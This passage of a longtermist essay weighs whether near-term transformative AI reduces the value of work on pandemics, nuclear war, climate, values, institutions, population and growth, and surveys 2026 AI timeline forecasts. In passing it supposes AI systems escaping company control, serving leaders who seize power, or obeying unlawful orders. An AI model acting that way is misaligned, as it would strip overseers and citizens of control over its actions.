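The advocates of AI careers say their argument depends most on how dangerous engineered pandemics are, and they think Ord greatly overestimates the danger. They argue that a thousand survivors might be enough to repopulate the world, and they expect a disease to threaten humanity's existence only if it spreads for a long time before anyone notices. They think metagenomic sequencing, the method behind the monitoring network in the earlier example, should soon prevent such undetected spread. They expect most of any remaining risk to come after 2050, by which time they think transformative AI will probably exist.

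Part of this argument works against its conclusion. Sequencing can catch a hidden virus only if someone pays for the laboratories and collects the samples, which is itself work on pandemics. If the risk is low because people are doing this work, stopping it would raise the risk.

Other people interested in biosecurity also doubt that a disease could kill everyone. *People in bunkers, sardines and why biorisks may be overrated* makes the case, and a reader there observed that an attacker who killed most people would still have to kill the survivors, who could use that time to protect themselves. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, from a series in which Thorstad questions leading estimates, examines Ord's reasoning about biology. Ord worries that as biotechnology gets easier to use, thousands or millions of times as many people will be able to do harm, making it more likely that one of them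 wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. That is a reason to expect more attacks, but even many attacks could fail to cause extinction.

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at Open Philanthropy, puts the risk of extinction from a biological catastrophe at 1 to 3 per cent within our lifetimes. A forecaster who debated the advocates of AI careers would say only that his figure for extinction by 2045 was substantially higher than 1 in 10,000. When the advocates asked how this could plausibly happen, others replied that publishing a detailed story might help someone carry it out. This is a fair reason for withholding details, but it makes the higher estimates hard for outsiders to check.

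One reply to the advocates is that a pandemic could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone, because civilisation could collapse and the survivors might never rebuild it. If the chance that they fail to rebuild is 10 per cent, a collapse counts as a tenth of an existential catastrophe. The advocates answered that a 5 per cent chance of collapse from disease would then amount to a 0.5 per cent existential risk, a twentieth of the 10 per cent risk that they, like Ord, assign to AI. They concluded that work on biological risks would deserve more than about a twentieth of longtermists' careers only if the risk of collapse were above 5 per cent.

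That conclusion assumes that people should divide their effort in proportion to the size of each risk. But if a thousand people already worked on AI and twenty on pandemics, the next person might do more good on pandemics even if AI were twenty times as dangerous. The advocates say they assume constant returns for the first few thousand people, but a person choosing between the two careers needs to know whether returns are in fact constant.

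Past pandemics are not a reliable guide to how bad an engineered one could be. According to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, societies have recovered from outbreaks that killed up to half their population, but it now seems possible that people could create diseases that kill more. *The four pillars*, a plan for biological defence, cites the Soviet weapons programme, which tried to combine smallpox with Ebola and produced a strain of plague resistant to more than 15 antibiotics. The plan recommends developing defences that work against any pathogen, because nobody can list every disease an attacker might make.

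Mirror life is a harder case for the argument about survivors. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports researchers' estimate that scientists could make mirror microbes in 10 to 30 years for about half a billion dollars. An ordinary epidemic slows down when it runs out of people to infect. But if mirror bacteria spread through soil and water, survivors would face a continuing risk of fatal infection, even on an island if the bacteria could live there. The loss of other species could also disrupt their food supply. If transformative AI arrived within five years, it would probably come before mirror microbes, unless AI itself sped up their creation.

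Evidence about AI's effect on biology supports changing the kind of pandemic work people do. In one survey, experts forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 if AI had enabled 10 or 50 per cent of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. They thought two measures together would bring the risk back close to its level without AI's help. Developers would keep their most advanced models private and protect them against tricks that get round their safeguards, and governments would require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

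These are forecasts, and an influenza epidemic would fall far short of causing extinction. But the second measure does not involve changing any AI system, and improvements in AI have made it more important. A specialist in controls on genetic material may therefore have good reason to stay in that field, even if a new graduate without a specialism would do more good in AI.

### Nuclear and great-power war

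The advocates of AI careers also doubt that nuclear war would kill everyone, and Ord puts the existential risk from it at only 1 in 1,000 over a century. That low estimate depends heavily on confidence that civilisation would recover from a collapse, and a commenter on Thorstad's post thinks the movement is too confident of this. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a full nuclear war this century is 10 per cent. The existential risk would be 1 in 1,000 if civilisation failed to recover from 1 per cent of such wars, and 1 in 100 if it failed to recover from 10 per cent.

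AI could also make a war more likely. The commenter who suggested switching to quicker pandemic projects thinks it probably will, through AI in weapons systems or tension over AI itself. The reasoning about races in the previous section suggests how that tension could arise, but there have been no wars over superintelligence from which to estimate the size of the effect.

On the square-root scale from that example, a government that was sure to lose the race and expected to get nothing would value that future at 0. It would value a war that left it with a tenth of the world's resources at 0.32, so it would prefer the war if it ignored the deaths. A treaty that guaranteed it 20 per cent would be worth 0.45, and with such a treaty it would prefer peace. Real governments do care about deaths, and a losing government might not know that it was losing. Still, an agreement to share the benefits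 of AI could be one of the better ways to prevent a nuclear war, and diplomats who understand nuclear weapons would be useful in negotiating it.

AI could also raise the risk of war by speeding up events. If it did so as much as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, leaders would have far less time to work out whether an attack was real. They might then let machines make part of the decision about how to respond, and a machine's error could start a war that no one intended.

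AI could also help to prevent war. It might verify arms treaties or find agreements that human negotiators miss. But rivals would have to trust the AI before relying on it for this, while suspicion alone is enough to drive a race. The dangers are therefore likely to come first, at least if nobody works to change that.

Large cuts in nuclear arsenals would take a long time to negotiate, so a funder who expects transformative AI soon might prefer projects that keep AI out of launch decisions or keep lines of communication open in a crisis. Preparing for a nuclear war could also help, for example by planning how to grow food if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight.

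A war between great powers would also add to other risks. 80,000 Hours notes that the risk of someone releasing an engineered pathogen might be especially high during such a conflict. Governments at war would also have less reason to let outsiders inspect their AI systems, and more reason to deploy them early. Preventing great-power war might therefore raise both s and a. Of the causes in this group, it is the clearest example of one whose long-run value could grow because transformative AI is close.

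### Climate change

Climate change threatens survival less directly. Warming of 10 to 20°C might cause extinction, but Thorstad notes that this much warming might require burning all the fossil fuel on Earth, and Ord doubts that even this would end humanity's prospects. Such extreme warming is very unlikely before an early AI transition, so climate work would do little to raise s, though it would do much more to help people who suffer from heat, floods and failed harvests.

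The commenter who would shift climate work from cutting emissions to adaptation is thinking of disasters that could happen in the next couple of decades. One is extreme weather on several continents at once, which could damage harvests in many countries in the same year. Another is the collapse of the subpolar gyre, a system of currents in the North Atlantic that affects the climate of surrounding countries.

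The case for shifting from cutting emissions to adaptation depends on how likely AI is to solve the emissions problem later. Suppose a project to cut emissions would prevent 10 units of harm between ten and twenty years from now, and another 90 after that. An adaptation project at the same cost would prevent 30 units within twenty years. If AI has an even chance of ending the harm from climate change after year twenty, the emissions project would still prevent an expected 55 units (10 + 45). Adaptation is better only if that chance is above about 78 per cent.

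These numbers are made up, but they show that the argument requires AI to remove the harm as well as arrive soon. AI may well find cheaper ways to generate and store electricity, but replacing existing power stations and factories would take longer, and governments would still have to deal with the companies and workers who depend on them. Carbon dioxide already emitted would also keep warming the planet unless someone removed it from the air.

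The shift to adaptation makes more sense for a longtermist who cares mainly about the transition to transformative AI. Most of the long-run damage from emissions would come after the transition, whereas a food crisis during negotiations over AI could do harm at the worst time. Even the critics say the idea that climate work would help countries handle AI is speculative. It would also be hard to show that spending on flood defences improved AI governance more than funding it directly.

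### Whether money has moved away

One reader told the critics of undercutting that AI strengthens the case for funding work on nuclear war and pandemics. The reader had the impression that funding for global poverty and animal welfare had held up, while funding for existential risks other than AI had "fallen dramatically". The critics did not dispute this but said they were not experts on that funding.

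The evidence on whether funders are leaving these causes is mixed. The biggest private funder of nuclear policy work has withdrawn, as Ord noted in 2024. In biosecurity, 80,000 Hours reported in 2025 that Snyder-Beattie's programme had given out hundreds of millions of dollars and was looking to give out hundreds of millions more, which does not look like a retreat from pandemics. His team believes its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half. But a running total doesn't show whether spending rose or fell from year to year, and one large programme could grow while smaller funders left. Annual grant totals for each cause would settle the question.

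The critics think funding for preventing other catastrophes could drop because of how funders draw up their budgets. Suppose a foundation sets aside $100 million a year for existential risk, including AI. Each extra dollar for AI then comes out of pandemic or nuclear work, even if the foundation thinks both have become more important. Its spending on poverty and animals stays the same because that money comes from a separate budget. The foundation might do better to compare the next AI grant with the weakest grant anywhere in its portfolio.

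A cause becomes more neglected when its funding falls. A donor who agrees that AI is the larger risk might therefore still do more good by replacing some of the lost funding for preventing nuclear war, unless that problem has shrunk or become harder to solve.

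## Other ways to shape the long run: values, institutions, population and growth

People have changed the course of history many times without AI. The Buddha and Muhammad founded religions that have lasted well over a thousand years, and many countries abolished slavery in the nineteenth century. If work of that kind can still affect the far future, longtermists who think AI subsumes every other cause may be neglecting it.

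In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill offers a general test for such work. A review in City Journal sums it up as a search for effects that are "significant, persistent, and contingent", where a contingent effect is one that would not have happened anyway. The prospect of transformative AI adds three more questions:

1. Does the effect survive the AI transition?
2. Does it matter if the transition comes late or never?
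3. Does it work mainly by changing how the transition goes?

Two writers on animal advocacy have considered whether the gains from campaigns like those against caging hens would survive transformative AI. They doubt that McDonald's would honour a pledge to buy cage-free eggs once AI had transformed the economy, since McDonald's might no longer exist. One estimate of a Polish charity's results assumed that companies' commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. The writers cut this to nine after making a rough allowance for AI. They want to find "levers that reach across the paradigm shift", a phrase that the critics of undercutting have taken up, but they know of no strong ones yet. They count any benefit after the transition as zero unless there is a specific reason to expect one, because trying to influence such an unfamiliar world could as easily do harm.

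This strict rule suits corporate pledges, but it less clearly suits moral values and laws, some of which have already lasted through several economic revolutions.

### Moral values and the abolition of slavery

MacAskill's main example of a contingent moral change is the abolition of slavery. According to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023), for most of the eighteenth century, Britons who thought about the transatlantic slave trade at all thought it could not be changed. In the late 1780s a small group of London activists began campaigning against it, and the movement spread faster than anyone could have predicted. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire.

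Few historians have accepted Eric Williams's economic explanation of abolition since Seymour Drescher attacked it in *Econocide* (1977). Williams, himself a historian, had argued in 1944 that industrialisation made slavery less and less profitable. MacAskill relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the timing of the British abolitionist movement to the American Revolution and its aftermath. He also doubts that slavery was sure to end as people became richer and better educated, according to a podcast summary by 80,000 Hours. MacAskill is fairly cautious. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes him as saying that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

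Some critics dispute MacAskill's explanation of how slavery ended. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that he attributes it to moral change and neglects revolution, war and the money that governments paid to slaveowners. The Haitian Revolution appears mainly in his endnotes, and the reviewer could not recall any mention of the American Civil War. *What We Owe the Past* calls his understanding of history "strangely naive" and uses British abolition as its example.

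These objections weaken the case for funding moral campaigners more than they weaken the claim that abolition was contingent, since wars and revolts can also have different outcomes. But anyone who hopes to repeat the abolitionists' success needs to know how much of it came from persuasion.

Moral changes can also be reversed. Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work for it in the 1940s, more than a century after Britain banned the slave trade. A change that a later regime can reverse will probably not last into the far future by itself. But if the values people hold when they build AI become fixed in it, a moral change would have to last only until the transition to transformative AI. MacAskill thinks civilisation is malleable now but may soon become fixed, possibly because of AGI.

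Such a deadline would also make the timing of moral change much more important. Suppose a reform will happen on its own at some point in the next 50 years, with every year equally likely, and a campaign would bring it forward by two years. If no values ever become permanent, the campaign gains two years. If AI fixes society's values in year 20, there is a 4 per cent chance that the campaign makes a permanent difference, because without it the reform would have come in the following two years, too late. By the same reasoning, the abolitionists changed the far future only if slavery would otherwise still have been widely accepted when AI arrived.

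Values can enter AI systems through their training text and model specifications. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill compared choosing an AI's character to choosing the personality of the world's entire workforce, including advisers to heads of state. He said a few people at a few companies currently make this choice. He expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, and thinks today's choices could set precedents for superintelligence. The writers on animal advocacy are less sure, because developers may train later systems with completely different methods. But today's models already help produce training data for their successors.

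How much the public's values matter would depend on the kind of AI developers build. The outcome would depend on users' values if the AI were fully obedient, and more on the developers if it had firm ethical views of its own. MacAskill favours a system between these two, which would help people reflect on their values without promoting a particular moral theory. He takes seriously the argument that a purely obedient system would be safer because an AI with no aims of its own has no reason to seize power, and he considers the question unsettled.

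The London campaigners also show the danger of fixing values too early. They opposed the slave trade, and slavery itself was abolished later. If Britain had permanently adopted their programme in 1790, its colonies might have kept slavery for ever. This is a reason to want AI systems that let people change their minds, though a ruler who controlled those systems could still refuse to change his own views.

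Moral campaigns may therefore reach the far future mainly through AI, as the mediation reading implies. But this doesn't make them less important than work on AI, because the values that go into AI come partly from such campaigns. If the transition never comes, the campaigns still help people and animals for as long as the resulting changes last.

### Constitutions and democratic checks

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton estimated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that half of national constitutions last no more than 19 years. If the chance of replacement were the same every year, about 70 per cent would survive ten years, but only about one in forty would survive a century. Writing a better constitution therefore looks like a poor way to influence the far future if constitutions continue to be replaced at this rate. If transformative AI arrives within ten years,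 however, a reform needs to last only until then. If the transition then makes institutions permanent, as in MacAskill's example of the American founders, the reform could last indefinitely. An early transition would therefore make institutional reform more valuable for the long run, provided that reformers can finish in time.

Democratic checks can also stop working during the transition even if nobody repeals them. Like a dictator, a president who wants to stay in office illegally depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed the president, the constitution's protections could disappear without any change to its text.

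Reformers would therefore need rules written for AI, such as a requirement that government AI systems refuse unlawful orders and a right for courts and legislators to inspect those systems. In the same interview, MacAskill named a constitutional crisis as one of the rare situations in which an AI's behaviour matters most. Designing such rules is work on AI by almost any definition, but a legislature has to pass them and a court has to enforce them. If a ruler had already disabled both, even an excellent proposal for controlling military AI would probably fail. In that case, the success or failure of ordinary work on elections and courts, done years earlier by people with no interest in AI, would have decided how the transition went.

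Harmful institutions can last too. The writers on animal advocacy point out that the US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products. If AI systems kept enforcing a rule like that, factory farms could stay in business after people had stopped eating the meat. The writers also worry about international agreements that protect "historical practices", and they think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive the transition. Some of the most useful institutional work might therefore be repealing bad rules, or adding clauses that make them expire unless legislators renew them.

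### Population decline

Unlike institutional reform, population decline matters most for the long run if transformative AI is slow to arrive. In *After the Spike* (2025), Spears and Geruso argue that the most likely future is one in which people have too few children to replace themselves. Births peaked in 2012 at 146 million, and two-thirds of people now live in countries with birth rates too low to sustain their populations. Demographers expect the world's population to peak between the 2060s and the 2080s. If every country then had the current American birth rate of about 1.6 children per pair of adults, the population could fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. In that case, only about 30 billion more people would ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far.

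Population would decline rapidly at any plausible birth rate below two children per woman. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculated in *With a Whimper*, an earlier chapter for longtermists, when births would fall below 10 million a year, a level last seen around 800 BCE.

| Long-run children per woman | Where this was normal in 2023 | Births fall below 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 |
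| 1.66 | United States | 2445 |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 |
| 1.0 | South Korea | 2270 |

They think a small population would be more vulnerable to extinction. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same however many people it threatens, and if incomes were equal, 10 billion people paying a tax of 0.1 per cent would raise twice as much as 10 million people paying 50 per cent. A small population would also produce fewer new ideas. Any number of people can use an idea such as Pythagoras's theorem, so each person who finds one can benefit everyone else. The economist Charles Jones has shown in a model that economic growth could end if the population keeps shrinking.

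The projection assumes that birth rates stay low for centuries. *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) describes it as a fall to about 560 million people, whom a minor disaster might wipe out, and finds this unconvincing. Karpf, in *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, objects that future generations may want different things. Spears and Geruso reply to this kind of doubt by pointing to the record so far. None of the 26 countries with good statistics where women's lifetime average has fallen below 1.9 children has ever returned to a level that would keep its population stable. Some religious groups have many children, but those children often leave the group, and one simulation suggests that such a group would need about seven centuries to have a major effect on the world's population. This is good evidence about the coming decades but much weaker evidence about the year 2400, since the oldest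 of these cases go back only to about 1950.

AI labour would undermine the economic part of the argument. If AI systems do almost all the thinking that research requires, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, losing half the world's human researchers would hardly matter. Spears and Geruso do not expect AI to prevent depopulation. In BCG Henderson Institute's *After the Spike with Dean Spears and Michael Geruso*, they discuss why AI and robots will not replace people. In *With a Whimper*, they write that "depopulation could win the race" and ask whether anyone should be confident that artificial wombs, robot nannies or digital minds will arrive within 300 years, before the number of scientists and engineers collapses.

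For that to happen, though, AI would have to fall far short of present expectations for a very long time. If there is a 5 per cent chance that transformative AI will not arrive before 2300, work on birth rates has about a twentieth of the long-run value it would have in a world without AI. It could still be worth funding, since few longtermists work on it. But the timing test for deferral favours waiting, because the danger is centuries away and AI would probably arrive first. Spears and Geruso answer that the basic research has to start early because nobody yet knows how to raise birth rates permanently. They add that each decade of delay in starting a recovery would leave the eventual stable population 8 per cent smaller. That loss would be permanent if people stayed on Earth and went on reproducing as they do now, but not if AI changed how many people a civilisation could create or support.

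Longer lives would do less than AI labour to offset the effects of a shrinking population. If each generation is four-fifths as large as the last, births halve about every 90 years. Doubling everyone's lifespan would double the number of people alive for a given number of births, which would make up for about 90 years of decline. After that the population would go on shrinking, unless people used the extra years to have more children. A cure for ageing that nearly abolished death could stop the decline, because a population with very few deaths needs very few births to maintain its size.

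AI could also make it easier to have children. Two participants in an online discussion of *With a Whimper* suggested that automation might cut the cost of childcare or the time parents feel they must spend on it. None of these possibilities would satisfy someone who values human lives for their own sake if people still chose small families. That person would see a rich world with few humans as a loss, even if machines did all the work.

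### Economic growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should aim for the highest rate of economic growth they can sustain, so long as they respect human rights. He counts leisure and the environment as part of wealth. His argument rests on compounding. He calculates that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. Because Cowen also thinks people should care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, he considers small differences in growth very important.

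The usual longtermist objection is that growth cannot continue for ever. If civilisation will eventually reach some highest level of wealth, faster growth only gets it there sooner. Suppose that a civilisation ends at a fixed date, T years from now, and spends nearly all of that time at its highest level of value, v per year. Reaching that level one year sooner adds about v, while the whole future is worth about T × v, so the gain is about 1/T of the future's value. If T is a billion years, reaching that level a year sooner is worth about as much as cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion.

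AI would make the head start even smaller. If a government raised growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent for ten years, the economy would end up about 5 per cent larger, putting it about two and a half years ahead at the old growth rate. But if automated factories then doubled output every two and a half years, that 5 per cent would put it only about two months ahead. Growth policy before the transition would therefore have almost no direct effect on the wealth of the far future.

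The objection is weaker if civilisation might never reach its highest level. MacAskill lists technological stagnation among the threats to the future. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year until it develops adequate defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 10 per cent, but if growth stalls and it takes 1,000 years, the risk is about 63 per cent. In this case faster growth affects whether civilisation reaches its highest level at all. This argument is strongest if AI disappoints and the population shrinks, because a shrinking number of human researchers would then have to develop the defences.

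If transformative AI is close, economic growth matters mostly for its effect on the transition. Richer countries can build more chips and power stations, which could bring AI sooner and give safety researchers less time. Growth could also make countries less desperate and more willing to cooperate. It is unclear which effect is larger, so a longtermist who expects AI soon has little reason to promote growth in general. Faster growth in one country could give it the lead in AI, but that would be good for the far future only if it would use the lead better than its rivals would.

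### How other causes feed into the transition

The critics of undercutting make a more general case for work outside AI. They argue that people who fear an AI catastrophe should want the world to be healthier, wealthier and more united when the danger arrives, and that optimists should want open governments, enough energy and ways of sharing wealth, so that people can benefit from what AI produces. They also see existing movements as a safeguard in case the AI era fixes moral views and institutions in place, since a movement that has disbanded couldn't influence what becomes permanent.

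This is a good reason to reject the claim that only direct work on AI safety helps, but the benefits may be small. A campaign for legal protection of animals, for example, might have a 10 per cent chance of success. If it succeeded, the law might have a 10 per cent chance of affecting how developers train AI systems, and that effect might have a 10 per cent chance of lasting. The chance of a lasting effect would then be one in a thousand. A campaign aimed directly at developers would not need to change the law first, but it would still have to persuade them, and its effect might not last. The stakes may be high enough to justify either campaign, but a funder choosing between them would usually need a special reason to choose the legal one.

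One such reason is that the work takes too long to leave until the last moment. A ministry can hire an expert on AI within months, but it takes years to train judges or build a movement that legislators listen to. A funder who expects transformative AI in three years would gain little by starting a new civil liberties movement. Paying an existing one to take on automated policing could work much faster, but that is possible only because earlier donors funded a movement that had nothing to do with AI.

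## How much the claim depends on AI arriving soon

Critics often object that supporters of the claim are too sure that transformative AI is near. In a discussion of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, more than a year before the forecasts below, one commenter gave three reasons for doubt. Clever people have often made bold forecasts that failed, such as those in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*. Investors, who have strong reasons to predict the economy correctly, were not betting on an imminent transformation. The commenter also suspected that people in effective altruism risked their reputation and funding by questioning short timelines, which are estimates that transformative AI is only a few years away.

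The post's writer replied that these points mostly concern track records and social pressure, whereas many people now base their views on trends in what AI can do and how much companies invest in it. The commenter thought large gains in office productivity were very plausible, but still thought it speculative that they would lead to a rapid and complete transformation.

### Three dates, not one

The two may have disagreed more about what follows from AI than about AI itself. A timeline can mean the date when highly capable AI exists or the later date when it has changed the rest of society. Whether either date matters to a project depends on when the project produces its benefits.

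Suppose that research on building health services in a poor country would bring equal benefits in each of the next thirty years, but becomes useless once AI has transformed the health system. If capable AI arrives in three years and takes two more to transform the health system, the research delivers five of its thirty years of benefit, or 17 per cent. That share rises to 77 per cent if the transformation takes twenty years instead of two, and to 73 per cent if the transformation takes two years but capable AI takes twenty to arrive. Slow adoption therefore protects the project about as well as slow invention does. A project that pays off entirely within three years loses nothing in any of these cases.

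Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists events that people mean by "timelines", including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. That point could come long before most of the economy changes. A company could lose control of its AI systems, or its leaders could use them to seize power, while hospitals still worked much as they do today. Evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt AI is therefore a good reason to continue the health research, but a weak reason to stop worrying about takeover.

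### The forecasts in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, also gave 80 per cent, with a median of 2047.

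Multiplying the experts' answers gives roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. But the definition is demanding. AI would not meet it if good professionals still did better in even one occupation, and the same panel thinks AI could transform society without meeting it. On Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, the experts gave an average chance of 35 per cent that AI would rank at least as high as agriculture by 2040, made up of 24 per cent that it would rank with agriculture and 11 per cent that it would rank with the rise of humans.

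The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much earlier dates for narrower milestones. One is the automated coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

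On 5 November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks (standard tests) at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

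The finding covers one company and the kind of well-specified task that a benchmark can score. Outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR also depends on the company's cooperation for its access.

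Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and thinks some people are overreacting, but he would be surprised if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028.

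| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters in the same survey | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
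| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI company could automate its own research years before a commercial product beat good lawyers, teachers and accountants at nearly everything they do on a computer. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But the last row uses a definition close to the panel's definition of AGI, and its date is still more than twenty years earlier than the panel's, so most of the gap is a real disagreement.

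### Are the short timelines overconfident?

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, contrary to the general suspicion that people exaggerate it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also expected too little, while leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow, although people had accused him at the time of believing the hype.

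METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes with a given rate of success. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

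These errors concern benchmarks over short periods, so they show that people misjudged how quickly AI would improve but leave open how quickly the economy will change. The AI Futures Project has also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent.

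The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have also moved a long way. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, but within a year the group had moved its dates earlier again. Other forecasters shifted similarly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of them and finds that only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, whereas everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Forecasters who move their dates by several years in both directions within eighteen months may be responding sensibly to evidence, but a funder should not treat their latest median as settled.

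A simple model shows why the dates are so unstable. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, prefer to forecast the automated coder from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They think time horizons are a poor guide because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

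months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is uplift today and U is the uplift at which AI could replace human coders. Kokotajlo estimates that u is 2, U is 20 and the doubling time is five months. U − 1 is then 19 times u − 1, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, roughly what surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, the date is late 2027. If u is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as a lower bound, it is spring 2030. All three dates are soon by the standards of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but the model assumes that the exponential trend continues, and much of the evidence for the trend comes from employees' impressions of their own productivity.

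### How fast society would change

Even a correct forecast of when capable AI arrives would not settle how soon it changes the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the best-known case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. After a method is invented, companies have to build useful products from it, and people and organisations have to learn to use them. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, partly because hospitals and other organisations where mistakes are dangerous adopt new tools cautiously.

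Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, advanced AI could do much of the work of adapting an organisation to its use. That would shorten planning and software development, but it would do less to speed up getting new hardware and energy, connecting to old computer systems, or winning the agreement of people who prefer things as they are. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that AI could compress a century of technical progress into a decade mostly concerns discovery, which could speed up greatly while many organisations changed slowly.

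Researchers analysed one survey of expert forecasts about jobs and the economy and found that the disagreement came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how quickly AI would improve. Better evidence about when AGI will arrive might therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved.

Evidence from inside AI companies supports some of the doubts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use their own systems, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research work than benchmarks suggest. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than in *AI 2027* or in extrapolations of METR's chart. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real work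 is messy.

Naam's finding and METR's may both be right. His data come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released comparable figures, and he measures real tasks where METR measured the growth of benchmark scores. METR's report contains a similar gap. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Either the staff overestimated or much of their extra work did not speed up progress. If AI loses so much of its apparent effect at a company that is unusually good at using it, it will probably lose more at a ministry of health. But METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in capabilities, so this is evidence of delay and does not establish a limit.

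### What uncertainty does to the value of a project

A funder does not have to know when AI will arrive to decide how much to discount a project. Suppose that a project is worth 1 if transformative AI does not come within ten years, and that it keeps a share k of that value if it does. The earlier formula for undercutting is one way to estimate k. If p is the chance that transformative AI comes within ten years, then

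expected value = (1 − p) × 1 + p × k

If AI has an even chance of arriving soon, a project that would keep 0.3 of its value after AI arrives is worth 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. A project whose value would instead rise to 1.5, as might happen with controls on the ingredients of biological weapons, is worth 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The table gives the results for other probabilities.

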